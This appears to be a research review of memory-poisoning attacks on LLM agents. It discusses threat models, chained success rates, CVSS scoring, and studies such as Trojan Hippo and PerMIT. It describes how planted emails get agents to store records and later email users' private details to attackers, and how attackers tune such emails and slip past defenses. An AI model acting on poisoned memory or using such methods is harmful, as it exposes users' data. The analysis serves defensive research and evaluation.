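A paper that gives the attacker the victim's embedding model is more realistic than it sounds, because a surrogate model would usually work nearly as well. Keeping the model's name secret therefore gives an operator little protection. Giving the attacker the stored records is also more realistic than it sounds if the attacker only needs to know what they are generally like, since similar records would usually work nearly as well.

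The attacker's knowledge of the memory software deserves more attention. If the victim uses an open-source system with its default settings, the attacker can practise on an accurate copy, so the success rate measured with a well-informed attacker is a reasonable guide. For a private system that outsiders can't run, that rate is probably too high by 10 to 20 percentage points, and perhaps by more if the design is unusual. This applies to the success rates for the well-informed attacker in *Trojan Hippo*, though the remaining risk is too large to dismiss.

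The assumption about future queries depends most on the individual victim. An operator can check it by listing the requests the agent handles every week and identifying which ones a stranger could predict. A planted record is most likely to take effect on those requests, so they are the ones to use when testing the agent.

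## Turning a reported success rate into a risk estimate

Most published success rates start at the point where the attacker has already reached the agent. They leave out how often that happens, and some also leave out whether the agent stores or retrieves the planted text. For an attack through outside content, the full chance of success is

$$P = P(E)\times P(S\mid E)\times P(R\mid S)\times P(A\mid R)$$

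Here $E$ means that the agent reads the attacker's content, $S$ that it stores the content, $R$ that a later session retrieves it, and $A$ that the agent then does what the attacker wanted. For example, $P(R\mid S)$ is the chance that a later session retrieves the content, given that the agent stored it. For a direct-write attacker, $P(E)$ is the chance of getting into the database, and storage is almost certain once the attacker is in. For a query-only attacker, $P(E)$ is the chance that someone with an account tries the attack.

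### Stages that a published rate already includes

The table shows where some of the best-known figures fit into this chain.

| Reported figure | Stages it includes | What a risk estimate must add |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: 4.7% of later tasks (A-MEM, populated memory) | Storage, retrieval, action | The chance that the agent reads the text |
| Pulipaka and colleagues: 60–89% of related agent tasks | Action | Reading, storage and retrieval |
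| Dash and colleagues: 64.7% of saved memories (Hermes) | Retrieval, action | Reading and storage |
| Dong and colleagues: 76.8% of test queries | Storage, retrieval, action | The chance that a user attacks, and that the victim asks about the chosen subject |
| Chen and colleagues: 62.6% of tests | Retrieval, action | Database access, and the trigger in the victim's query |
| Zhang and colleagues: 87.5% of cases (OpenClaw) | Storage, retrieval, action | The chance that the agent reads the email and a relevant request follows |

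Counting a stage twice makes an attack look less likely than it is. Yang and colleagues calculate the retrieval rate over all later sessions, including those in runs where the memory system never stored the text, so the rate already accounts for storage failures. With a populated memory, Mem0 stored the text in 47.6% of runs and retrieved it in 19.4% of later sessions. The agent acted on the text in 13.3% of the sessions where it was retrieved. Multiplying the last two figures gives the attack's success rate, 2.6% of later sessions. Multiplying by 47.6% as well would count storage twice and give 1.2%.

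Pulipaka and colleagues make each rate conditional on the previous stage, so their three rates can be multiplied. For GPT-5.4 and requests related to a planted action goal, the rates are 81.0% for storage, 90.1% for retrieval and 86.3% for action, which gives 63.0%. The paper's main results give a storage rate of 97.0% for this model and type of goal, which would raise the product to about 75%.

A success rate can also depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeed 27.5% of the time from start to finish when the agent searches memory by similarity and requests are unrelated to the planted action goal. They multiply the rates for storage (66%), retrieval (100%) and action (41.7%). But the 41.7% comes from tests with a different retrieval method, in which a language model picked the memories that seemed relevant. It picked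 only 12 of the 66 planted memories, and Gemini acted on five of those. Gemini would probably act less often on the other 54. When the researchers instead put every memory in context, which also makes retrieval 100%, Gemini acted on seven of the 66. That gives a start-to-finish rate of 7%, which is probably closer to the true rate for similarity search.

The storage rate depends on which model writes to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five small models acting as memory managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 63.8%. Changing only the memory manager could therefore halve the risk or more than double it.

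### From one task to many

With a populated memory, A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 37.98% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 12.27% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives a 4.66% chance that the attack affects a particular later task. An operator may care more about the chance that it affects at least one.

For Memora the figure is 5.32% per task, and a run had about 21 later tasks on average. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

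$$1-(1-0.0532)^{21}\approx 68\%$$

Yang and colleagues observed 45.16%, or 56 of 124 runs. Part of the gap arises because the runs varied in length, from 4 to 59 later tasks. Extra tasks add little to a run that would probably have had a success anyway, so the long runs don't make up for the short ones. Repeating the calculation for each length and averaging the results gives 59%.

The remaining gap suggests that successes cluster in certain runs. Memora's runs contained about 138 affected tasks, or about 2.5 for each of the 56 affected runs. An agent that has followed the planted text once may save the result and follow it again, while in another run the agent may never retrieve the text. Some of the attacker's four aims may also have been harder to achieve than others.

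With Letta, affected tasks clustered in the same runs much more strongly when the attacker used tuned text, the memory started empty and the tasks were similar. The attack affected 46.3% of later tasks, but only 50.5% of runs had at least one affected task. If tasks had been affected independently, about 95% of runs would have had one. Affected runs had about seven affected tasks on average, and the average run had fewer than eight later tasks. The attack therefore affected either nearly all the later tasks in a run or none of them, as one might expect from a system that keeps a block of memory in context in every session.

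The right figure depends on the harm. If a single payment to the attacker would be a disaster, the 45% matters most. If each forwarded invoice adds a similar amount of harm, the average number of affected tasks is more useful. For Memora, that average is 5.32% of 21 tasks, or about 1.1 per run. Clustering doesn't change this average, but because of it more than half of operators would see no harm and some would see several incidents.

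### Adding the chance of exposure

In every *MemoryDojo* run, the agent reads the malicious text, so $P(E)$ is 1. No study covered so far measures how often a deployed agent reads such text, so the exposure rates in the next table are invented. The other figures use the share of populated-memory runs with at least one affected task, which was 12.9% for Graphiti and 45.2% for Memora.

| Chance that the agent reads the text (invented) | Attack works at least once, Graphiti | Attack works at least once, Memora |
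|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.13% | 0.45% |
| 1 in 2 | 6.5% | 22.6% |

Changing the memory system multiplies the risk by 3.5, while changing the exposure rate from the top row to the bottom row multiplies it by 5,000. For an agent that visits a few well-known websites, even the top row's rate may be too high. If an agent reads every incoming email, an attacker can make exposure almost certain by sending one, so the main uncertainty is whether anyone will try.

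An attacker can also try more than once. If each email had a 5% chance of working and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten emails would work about 40% of the time. Emails to the same agent are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that stops one will probably stop others like it. The 40% estimate is therefore more realistic for an attacker who varies the emails than for one who keeps resending the same text.

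An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a true success rate above zero. Letta had no affected tasks in 124 runs with a populated memory. Even if the true rate were 2.4% per run, 124 independent runs would produce no successes about one time in 20. The runs reused the same 31 task sequences, so they may not be independent, and the true rate could be somewhat higher than 2.4%.

### Why MemForm's rates are not attack frequencies

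*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 35% to 84% across six models on multiple-choice tasks and 49% to 87% on free-form ones. It compares an agent whose memory formed normally with one whose memory formation the researchers manipulated. In some tests, they write false content directly or fabricate past experiences. In others, all the experiences are genuine, but the researchers change the context they come from, which ones the agent keeps, or the order in which it processes them.

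They count only what they call eligible queries. The agent must answer such a query as intended both with no memory and with normally formed memory, and the success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|Q_{\text{atk}}|}{|Q_{\text{elig}}|}$$

where $Q_{\text{elig}}$ is the set of eligible queries and $Q_{\text{atk}}$ the eligible queries on which the manipulated memory produces the attacker's chosen behaviour. Suppose that 60 of 100 queries are eligible and the attack changes 42 of them. The success rate is 70%, but the attack changed only 42% of all the queries.

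This rule is a good way to isolate the effect of the manipulation because it removes mistakes the agent would have made anyway. Chen and colleagues' final-effect measure doesn't do this, so it may count some ordinary errors as successful attacks. But the rule also removes questions the agent can answer only from memory, such as which address a supplier uses. Many realistic attacks target those questions, so the MemForm rates can't be applied to them.

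Some of the change in behaviour also happens without an attacker. When Pan and colleagues arranged experiences in a harmful order, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the intended behaviour on 42.1% of eligible queries. With random orders it did so on 77.5%, so more than a fifth of the answers changed by chance. The attacker adds the remaining difference of about 35 percentage points, but must somehow control the order in which the agent processes its own experiences.

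Pan and colleagues warn that their measurements are "not estimates of attack prevalence in deployment" and don't cover the cost of an attack or its success from start to finish. Their experiments cover the later stages of the chain and assume that the attacker can already interfere with memory formation, but how often that is possible depends on the agent.

Averages can also mislead in their tests of defenses. A-MemGuard reduced the average success rate on DeepSeek from 58.8% to 50.6%, mostly by cutting the success rate of the attack on ordering from 56.8% to 21.4%. When the attack changed which experiences the agent kept, success rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%. Subtracting the average reduction of about eight points from every risk estimate would therefore give the wrong result for both attacks.

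### Three attackers at one clinic

A hypothetical clinic has 40 staff and an agent that answers questions about patients and drafts messages. The agent saves finished tasks in a shared memory store and keeps what it learns from each person's email in a separate personal memory. The clinic worries about an intruder who gets into the database, a colleague who misuses the shared memory, and a stranger who sends emails.

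The figures below are invented, but the success rates are within the range that researchers have reported for similar attackers. Harm is measured in staff-weeks, so a false record that affects ten people for eight weeks counts as 80.

| | Direct writer | Colleague | Outside emailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that the attacker reaches the agent | 1% | 2% | 30% |
| Success rate after that | 60% | 50% | 10% |
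| Chance per year of a successful attack | 0.6% | 1% | 3% |
| Staff affected | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Weeks until someone removes the record | 26 | 8 | 4 |
| Expected harm per year, in staff-weeks | 6.24 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

An attacker who sends an email is the most likely to succeed, and one who writes directly to memory is the least likely. The ranking by expected harm is the reverse, because the direct writer can reach every user's memory and choose a record that is hard to notice. The emailer reaches only one person, who may soon notice that the agent keeps getting something wrong.

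Different assumptions can change this ranking.

| Change to the example | Direct writer | Colleague | Outside emailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.24 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| The emailer practises on a copy and succeeds 87.5% of the time | 6.24 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| The agent saves facts from email in the shared store | 6.24 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| Both of these | 6.24 | 0.80 | 42.00 |
| Someone checks the memory every week and removes false records | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

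The clinic can decide where the agent saves facts from email, though it can't control how well a stranger prepares. Even a well-prepared emailer does less expected harm than the direct writer if the memories are separate, but almost seven times as much if the store is shared. A weekly check reduces all three risks if the person checking can recognise a false record.

Counting staff-weeks also treats every kind of error as equally bad. A false record about a drug dose could do far more damage in a day than a wrong supplier address could in a year, so a real clinic should score such records separately. It should also adjust the success rate for the kind of work its agent does. Pulipaka and colleagues found that once a planted memory was in context, agents acted on it in 50% of tests involving a medical scribe (27 of 54), 90% of those involving server administration and 9% of those involving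 social media management.

Averages also don't show how severe a rare event would be. On the original figures, the direct writer succeeds about once in 167 years and causes 1,040 staff-weeks of harm each time, while the emailer succeeds about once in 33 years and causes four staff-weeks. A clinic that could cope with a small error but not with months of bad answers to everyone should give the direct writer even more weight than the averages suggest.

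### How CVSS scores the same attackers

Security teams usually score software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Three of its fields contain much the same information as a threat model. Attack Vector records how remote the attacker can be, Privileges Required records what access the attacker needs beforehand, and User Interaction records whether another person has to take part.

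CVSS version 3.1, which many analysts still use, combines these with attack complexity into an exploitability score:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$AV$ is 0.85 for a network attack, and $AC$ is 0.77 for an attack of low complexity. If the harm stays within the flawed component, $PR$ is 0.85 when the attacker needs no privileges, 0.62 when they need an ordinary account and 0.27 when they need an administrator's. $UI$ is 0.85 if nobody else has to take part and 0.62 if somebody does. The table applies these values to the clinic.

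| Attacker | Privileges required | User interaction | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writer, database without a login | None | None | 3.89 |
| Direct writer with an administrator's account | High | None | 1.23 |
| Colleague with an ordinary account | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Emailer, agent reads mail by itself | None | None | 3.89 |
| Emailer, staff member must give the agent the message | None | Required | 2.84 |

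The direct writer gets either the highest or the lowest score, depending on how the clinic protects its database. A paper that says only that the attacker can insert records doesn't make this useful distinction. But the colleague gets the same score as an emailer who needs a staff member's help, even though the two attacks in the example differ in how likely they are, how many people they affect and how long the harm lasts.

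*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies the same method to prompt injection attacks that steer an AI system's clinical recommendations. It gives a score of 3.89 for an attacker who takes over a user's computer, 2.84 for a malicious user and 2.07 for an attacker with a stolen access key. The scores come from known flaws in other software, which stand in for each step of the attack. The stolen key scores lowest because the flaw standing in for it requires user interaction. Without that requirement, it would score 2.84, the same as the malicious user.

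FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides user interaction into passive, where the victim is just using the system normally (for example, visiting a website that someone has altered), and active, where the victim must do something specific, such as importing a file in a particular way. An assistant that saves a false memory only when the user uploads a document would probably count as active. If the agent reads an email automatically but the harm occurs only when someone asks an ordinary question, passive seems a better fit. Analysts could disagree, because the person who asks the question plays no part in planting the record.

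Version 4.0 also has a field for conditions outside the attacker's full control that may make an attack work only some of the time. A planted record that has to compete for retrieval seems to fit this description. But the field has only two values, so an attack that works 5% of the time and one that works 87.5% of the time could receive the same score.

Several assumptions from earlier sections make no difference to the CVSS Base score, the part that a software maker usually publishes. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the target system well, so an attack doesn't score lower because it requires inside knowledge of the memory software. If a flaw exists only in one configuration, analysts must score the product as if it were set up that way. A product that shares memory only when an administrator turns sharing on is therefore scored with sharing on. No part of CVSS measures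 how many customers are affected.

Operators can correct for some of this with the Environmental fields, which describe their own installation and its protections. The Threat fields record whether anyone has published or used a working attack. If nobody fills these in, CVSS uses default values that assume the worst case. NIST, the US standards agency, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

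#### Scores and categories for AI systems

*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports average severity scores (CVSS 4.0 Base) for different categories of malicious add-ons for AI agents. Memory poisoning had the highest average, at 4.54, compared with 4.16 for command injection, which makes a program run the attacker's commands, and 3.57 for prompt injection. This is some evidence that memory poisoning can be as severe as better-known attacks. But the scores apply to add-ons that someone has already installed, and they don't measure how likely each attack is.

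The risk estimate also depends on the choice of scenario. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates threats to LLM systems with both CVSS 3.1 and a method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The OWASP method estimates likelihood and impact separately, which suits the clinic's problem better. But each rating is still based on one imagined way of carrying out the attack, so the same threat could get very different ratings depending on whether the scenario involves an open database or a stolen administrator's account.

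OWASP is also developing a scoring system for AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* argues that CVSS doesn't adequately cover inputs designed to manipulate a model, or systems whose behaviour changes without notice after retraining or a small change in the prompt. The second problem also appeared in the tests of GPT-5.5, where the results depended so much on the set-up that a score for the model alone would be misleading.

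OWASP's list of risks for AI agents and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both include memory poisoning. The entries give security teams a common name for the attack, but that name covers all three of the clinic's attackers, so a report that uses it also has to specify who could carry out the attack and whose memory it would reach.

### Why vendors have rated memory flaws as minor

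Vendors' responses to memory flaws make more sense when matched to a stage in the chain. Google's low rating for Rehberger's attack on Gemini fits a small $P(E)$, since the attack needs a lot of help from the victim. The rating wouldn't carry over to an agent that reads strangers' documents on its own, even if it used the same model and memory tool.

OpenClaw's developers and Anthropic defend their position on edited memory files with an argument about privileges. A paper reporting 100% success for an attacker who can already edit the file wouldn't weaken that argument. But it doesn't apply to the attacker who sends an email and relies on the agent to write the record.

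Amazon's optional filter makes an agent less likely to store poisoned memories if the customer turns it on. The risk is unchanged for customers who run the default configuration that Unit 42 tested, regardless of how Amazon classifies the flaw.

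## Choosing the attacker for a new study

A researcher who tests a memory defense has to decide how much power to give the attacker. A powerful attacker is better at exposing weaknesses, but a typical one gives a better estimate of risk. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, argues in its threat model that letting the attacker change anything the agent reads helps to validate a defense but overstates what real attackers can do.

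### Why researchers assume a strong attacker

The best-known argument for assuming a strong attacker is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) follows the principle by assuming that the attacker knows an agent's prompt templates and tools. The same assumption is reasonable for memory, because much memory software is open source. But the principle covers only what attackers know. It gives no reason to assume that they can write to the database, which is closer to assuming that they have the key.

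A second argument is that attackers improve, so a defense that stops today's attacks may fail next year. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, an older attack rarely worked on two GPT models, but one found by automated search nearly always did. This is a good reason to let the attacker practise and rewrite the attack text many times, but a weaker reason to give the attacker new access, because practice doesn't give someone who can send an email the access of a database administrator.

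The third argument is that a defense which survives a strong attacker will also survive weaker ones, so researchers needn't test them all.

### When surviving a strong attacker isn't enough

Let $W$ and $S$ be the sets of attacks that a weak and a strong attacker can carry out, and $P(a)$ the chance that attack $a$ beats the defense. Then

$$\max_{a\in W}P(a)\le\max_{a\in S}P(a)\quad\text{if } W\subseteq S$$

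The strong attacker must therefore be able to do everything the weak one can. The researchers must also have found something close to the strong attacker's best attack, because an experiment measures only the attacks they tried.

The first condition seems to hold for a direct-write attacker, who can store the exact words of any record that an email could leave behind. That is enough if a defense looks only at the content of records. But SMSR uses signatures to check where a record came from. The agent signs what it saves from an email, and the direct-write attacker can't produce that signature. The supposedly weaker email attacker can therefore get a signed record into memory when the stronger one can't, so blocking every direct write doesn't stop a poisoned email.

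Other defenses have similar gaps. The table follows from how each one works.

| Defense | Direct-write attacker | Malicious user of a shared memory | Outside-content attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Blocked without the key | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Separate memory for each user | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Saving only users' own messages | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked unless the text arrives in the user's message |

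The three rows can't all be ranked from weak to strong, and researchers use those words inconsistently. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the *Trojan Hippo* study, calls direct writing and malicious users a "weaker and less realistic threat model" in its introduction, but says in its related work section that such attacks "assume stronger access than we do". Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory, which they treat as a stronger threat model, although sharing is a property of the product and doesn't help an attacker who has no account.

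The second condition can fail even when all attackers use the same route. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defense looks better against a strictly more powerful attacker. Such a result is a sign that the test was incomplete, since the more powerful attacker could have copied the weaker one.

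In Hofer and colleagues' tests on the model Qwen3-4B, a method that uses the model's internal weights succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a search that needs only the model's replies succeeded 45.2% of the time. They attribute the lower figure to the first method being unstable when run with a practical amount of computation. An attacker who had the weights could also have run the second method, so 24.1% is not the highest success rate that attacker could reach.

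The attacker described in a threat model can also be stronger than the one the researchers test, so a reviewer should judge an attacker's strength by what the researchers tried. Sunil and colleagues, for example, allow their attacker as many queries as the system's rate limits permit, but their experiments use only two or four for each version of the attack.

### What the older debate adds

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers had a similar argument years earlier. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to cause a model to make mistakes. More than fifty papers used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing real case in which an attacker would need the change to be undetectable.

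The best-known example in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" is a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual model, whereas anyone can knock the sign over. The paper asks whether a motivated attacker would choose the studied method over one that involves no machine learning, and it calls on security researchers to describe at least one realistic case that fits the rules they assume for the attacker.

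Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. (An attacker with access to a model's weights can compute gradients to find which small changes to an input would have the most effect.) They found no incident in the AI Incident Database that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that have been known for decades.

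They also criticise how researchers measure the resources an attack requires. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Counting queries alone would leave out the time the winners probably spent preparing.

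A database of reported incidents will miss attacks that nobody noticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't "yet" prove the claim in their title.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) addressed the same debate by re-examining poisoning attacks on production federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on AI systems, most of them from MITRE ATLAS. Some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose, and others wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. The same caution applies to memory poisoning, where Das and colleagues say that "real-world attacks" confirm the threat but cite demonstrations by security researchers.

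*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tests image attacks on commercial cloud services. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 95%, but the attacks were less effective on the real services, and the paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in evaluation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detection systems because outsiders can neither see nor query the model. Most defenses against such attacks therefore require substantial resources and bring little benefit.

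*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a good reason to test with gradient attacks even when real attackers have no gradients. Such an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that help, so a gradient attack can stand in for patient trial and error. The same argument can justify the automated searches in memory research, which stand in for a person rewriting an email until it works on a copy of the agent. It doesn't justify assuming that the attacker has database access, because trial and error on a copy won't provide it.

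The objections to strong attackers are therefore strongest when they concern access. If a company is mainly exposed through its inbox, a paper about attackers who write directly to memory could persuade it to buy record signing and leave the inbox as it was. Researchers who concentrate on computed triggers could also overlook simpler methods. The 31 companies that Microsoft caught trying to influence assistants, for example, used prewritten prompts in ordinary links.

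### Trojan Hippo as a realistic test

Das and colleagues tried to build a realistic attacker into a reusable test. They designed it around three principles:

- **Realism:** the user is trusted, and the attacker can only send content that the agent reads.
- **Adaptiveness:** an automated search keeps improving the attack, so the test doesn't become outdated when models or defenses change.
- **Capability trade-off:** the researchers measure which useful tasks each defense breaks.

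The test uses a simulated assistant that can read, search and send email. In the first stage, the user asks it to read the inbox, and the assistant saves something from the attacker's message. In a later session, the user mentions private details while asking about finance, health, law, tax or identity documents. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails all those details to the attacker.

The attacker chooses the email's sender name, subject and text but can't impersonate the user or alter messages from real contacts. As in the earlier version, the attacker knows how the agent is built. The search generates eight new versions of the email per round, for up to 40 rounds, and a language model scores them and suggests improvements. The search produces a separate email for each combination of topic, memory system and defense. The researchers test these emails on four cases that weren't used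 in the search.

The paper compares four memory systems. The first is a list that the agent edits and reads in every session, as in some chat assistants. The second, Mem0, extracts facts from conversations. The third, called RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) in the paper, cuts conversations into 512-character pieces and retrieves the eight closest to the user's message. The fourth keeps as much recent history as fits in the context window.

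The four defenses act at different points:

- Save only the user's own messages.
- Save nothing more in a session once the agent has read the inbox.
- Limit each saved record to 80 characters, so that an instruction is cut short or split up.
- Label anything that may come from outsiders, and block outgoing email in any session that contains it. Das and colleagues call this the provable policy.

#### Attack success with and without a defense

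The table gives attack success rates after 100 ordinary sessions. The first figure in each cell is for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the second for GPT-5-mini.

| Defense | Editable list | Mem0 | RAG | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 15% | 80%, 85% | 85%, 80% | 100%, 60% |
| Save only user messages | Not applicable | 10%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 5%, 0% |
| No saving after reading the inbox | 0%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
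| 80-character limit | 85%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 30%, 15% | Not applicable |
| Provable policy | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The attack on Gemini did not steadily weaken over the 100 sessions. But the ordinary sessions came after the planting and avoided the sensitive topics, so they probably produced few records to compete with the planted one. The order of the sessions also mattered a great deal. When the researchers shuffled them in 20 repeat runs with the recent-history system, 14 runs reached 100% success and the other six did much worse.

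Das and colleagues report 60 runs behind each figure, but every rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 separate outcomes. If all 60 runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. With only 20 independent outcomes, that limit rises to about 14%. A zero in the table for any of the first three defenses therefore doesn't prove that the attack can't work.

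#### What each defense breaks

The researchers gave the assistant seven kinds of harmless task. These are the results for Gemini with RAG.

| Task | No defense | Only user messages | No saving after inbox | 80 characters | Provable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall facts the user gave | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall them after a very long history | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
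| Recall the assistant's own suggestions | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall facts from a session that read the inbox | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Send a reply the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using facts from an earlier trusted session | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Reply using facts from a session that read the inbox | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Average | 99% | 89% | 71% | 89% | 71% |

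Saving only user messages and limiting records to 80 characters have the same average, but they would feel very different to use. The first defense ruins one kind of task, while the second causes smaller losses in several. Das and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean. For success rates $u_1,\dots,u_7$ it is

$$\frac{7}{\sum_{i=1}^{7}1/u_i}$$

which low values pull down sharply. It is 70% for the first defense and 88% for the second. If any rate is zero, they count the harmonic mean as zero, as happens with both defenses in the table that average 71%.

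Neither average fits every user. For example, someone who never asks the assistant to send mail would lose little under the provable policy. Das and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of task by how often a deployment's users need it, but they found no public data on how people use such assistants.

#### Repeating the test on other models

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran Trojan Hippo on seven more models. The table combines their undefended results with those of Das and colleagues, who also took the emails tuned on GPT-5-mini and tested them unchanged on GPT-5.

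| Model | RAG | Mem0 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 80% | Das and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 85% | Das and colleagues |
| GPT-5, emails tuned on GPT-5-mini | 70% | 0% | Das and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 5% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 35% | 5% | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | Jiang and colleagues |
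| GLM-5 | 10% | 15% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | Jiang and colleagues |

The abstract's "up to 85–100%" is accurate for the models that Das and colleagues attacked directly, but a poor guess for most of the other models. A low rate is reassuring only if the attacker had a fair chance to tune the emails to that model. For example, the drop from 85% to 0% on Mem0 in the GPT-5 row could come from a more resistant model or from emails suited to a different one.

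Defenses also gave uneven results. A-MemGuard clearly weakened MINJA in Li and colleagues' test. Jiang and colleagues tested their own version of A-MemGuard against Trojan Hippo with RAG. It cut the attack's success rate from 35% to 10% on Qwen, but only from 80% to 70% on Kimi. On GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 20% to 25%.

They also found a bug in the code for the provable policy. When the assistant searches the inbox, one part of the program marks the session as untrusted, but the part that controls outgoing email doesn't receive the mark. On GLM-5, two of 20 attacks got through with the editable list and two of 20 with Mem0, though the logs don't establish that planted memories caused those emails. The bug may also explain why the assistant always succeeded at replying with facts from an earlier session, which the policy should block because the task involves reading the inbox and then sending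 mail. Das and colleagues' proof that the policy stops the attack still holds for the policy as designed, but a researcher also has to attack the software that people will run.

Jiang and colleagues' defense, PerMIT, hides untrusted memory from the main model until a person or a second model approves the exact text. They have a computer-checked proof that untrusted text can't reach a sensitive tool without approval. The proof covers any text an attacker could write, which no experiment can do, but it doesn't cover mistaken approvals. No attack succeeded when a model made the decision, but Jiang and colleagues haven't yet searched for text designed to fool that model. A strong attacker would be most useful for testing that model's decisions.

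### Matching the attacker to the question

The choice becomes easier once the researcher has decided what the study should establish.

| Question | Attacker to test |
|---|---|
| Does this defense work? | A well-prepared attacker who knows the defense, on every route it is supposed to protect |
| How much risk does this product face? | Attackers with the access that outsiders, users and staff really have, including unskilled ones |
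| Which memory system is safer? | The same attacker with the same search effort on each system, plus untuned text |
| Is a new kind of attack possible? | The attacker with the least access for whom it still works |

When testing a defense, it is sensible to assume by default that the attacker knows the system well and has had a long time to practice, because the defense's designer can't control either. The attacker's access should match the defense's purpose. A test of signed records needs an attacker who can write directly to memory, but if the paper claims that signing protects an agent's memory in general, a reviewer should ask for an email attack too.

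Gilmer and colleagues' question about whether the attacker has easier methods is useful for any of these studies. If the attacker must already run code on the victim's computer, the paper should explain what poisoning the memory adds. Following Apruzzese and colleagues, each paper should also report the attacker's preparation in hours and money, not just queries. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A simple filter that catches careless attackers may be worth using, provided nobody presents it as protection against careful ones.

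### A reporting checklist

1. **Start with a populated memory.** It should include ordinary records on the subject of the attack. With Letta, the *MemoryDojo* attack worked only in runs that began with an empty memory.
2. **Use unmodified memory software, and give its version and settings.** In Wang and colleagues' tests, AgentPoison often worked when the memory stored text unchanged, but almost never on Mem0.
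3. **State who can write to the memory and whose sessions read it.** Dong and colleagues supported their assumption of shared memory with a ChatGPT setting that is really about training. Dash and colleagues rule out shared memory in a single sentence, which tells readers that the results concern personal memory.
4. **Report success from start to finish, with a rate for each stage.** AgentPoison's "over 80%" counts only retrieval, and the 98% that Torres and colleagues report counts only storage. A study can begin at a later stage if the researchers make that clear. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), for example, starts with a contaminated memory and places the planting outside the evaluation.
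5. **Test a weaker attacker alongside the strong one, on the same agent.** The very different results for OpenClaw in MPBench and MemGhost don't tell us how much the attacker's preparation mattered, because the studies also differed in other ways. *MemoryDojo* makes this comparison properly, with tuned and untuned text on each memory system.
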